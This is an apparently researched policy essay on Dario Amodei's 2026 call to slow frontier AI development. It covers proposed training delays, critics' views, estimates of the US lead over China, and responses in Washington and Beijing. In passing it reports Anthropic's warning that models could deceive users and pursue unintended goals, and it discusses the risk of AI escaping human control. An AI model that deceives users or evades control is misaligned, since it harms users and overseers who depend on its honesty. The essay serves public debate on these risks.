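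That is the upward bend in the trend that Aschenbrenner predicted and wanted the United States to reach first. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has happened. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year on its capability index is an average since the first reasoning models, so it can't show whether the pace changed in the summer of 2026, and much of the other evidence is inside the companies.

His worry about control wasn't new either. In a statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic had already said that models could deceive their users and pursue unintended goals, even when their training seemed innocuous. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that by January 2026 he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. The Hugging Face incident then gave him a larger-scale example.

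His view of what a delay would achieve did change. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. He compares studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Compute figures can't confirm this, because it is a claim about alignment research.

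The Anthropic co-founder's views on geopolitics changed least. In May 2026 Anthropic still wanted democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028 and tighter limits on China's access to computing power. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in his September essay he opposes any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake the US and its allies, and still supports the restrictions on chips. His third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but he was already open to agreements with China in 2025, when he saw little Chinese interest in them.

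Amodei changed his advice mostly because he changed his mind about the speed of progress and the value of extra time. He still thinks China must not get ahead. He had always meant to use part of the lead for safety, and he now thinks it is time to do so.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a contradiction in this position. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong, why assume that the United States will still control it? Amodei can answer that control is likely with an extra year or two and much less likely without them. This makes his position consistent only if the extra time is as useful as he thinks.

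Self-interest is another possible explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. A limit on every company tends to protect the one in front. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let AI companies write their own rules, which is Karpf's main point, but it isn't evidence about whether the risk is real. Measures that Anthropic takes alone are better evidence of its sincerity, because they reduce its lead.

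### How much slower

Anthropic's own measures are modest. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei says the delay isn't a response to any incident. The company will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

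His proposed law would set a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Meanwhile, a much more capable model could be used for safety work but not to develop its successors. He would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, instead of capping computing power. He doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car rather than just ease off the accelerator. He assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models would come between the start of recursive self-improvement and the capability levels that worry him most, which he considers optimistic.

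Over six generations, the law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, about as much time as Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. The voluntary 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks. The actual delay could be shorter in both cases, because developers could keep working with their older models during each wait.

### What a slowdown would cost the United States

Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of that lead, putting China six to seven months behind. If American developers went at half speed and China kept up its pace, a six-month lead would disappear in a year.

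But ChinaTalk doubts that China would keep up its pace. Chinese companies learn from American models, copy proven methods, and use smuggled chips. If they could not follow closely, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies released new models six months later, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power or automated research would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases is less likely to shrink the lead, but it would not slow progress inside the laboratories, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

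Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published a year earlier, made a simpler version of the argument: the US had about ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years, and safety rules would cost too little to matter by comparison. Converting the tenfold advantage into one to two years is reasonable, since training compute growing 5x a year rises tenfold in about 1.4 years. If these estimates are right, the US doesn't have to choose between a large risk of losing control and a large risk of defeat, at least for a slowdown of some months. The estimates are less reassuring for the halt proposed by the MIRI researchers, which could last decades.

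### The response in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected slowing down, saying the US was ahead of China and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". His argument concerns the consequences of losing to China, and someone could agree with it while believing that the risk of losing control is high. His administration has been more receptive to monitoring. Amodei says the White House accord recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed, and he welcomes the incident hotline with China.

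Beijing's reaction was also hostile. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's language may not have helped. In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose, as the superpowers did in Cold War arms talks. IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them.

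Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would spare officials from deciding how much risk is worth taking to beat China, but they would still have to judge, ideally before anyone builds them, which systems people can't control.
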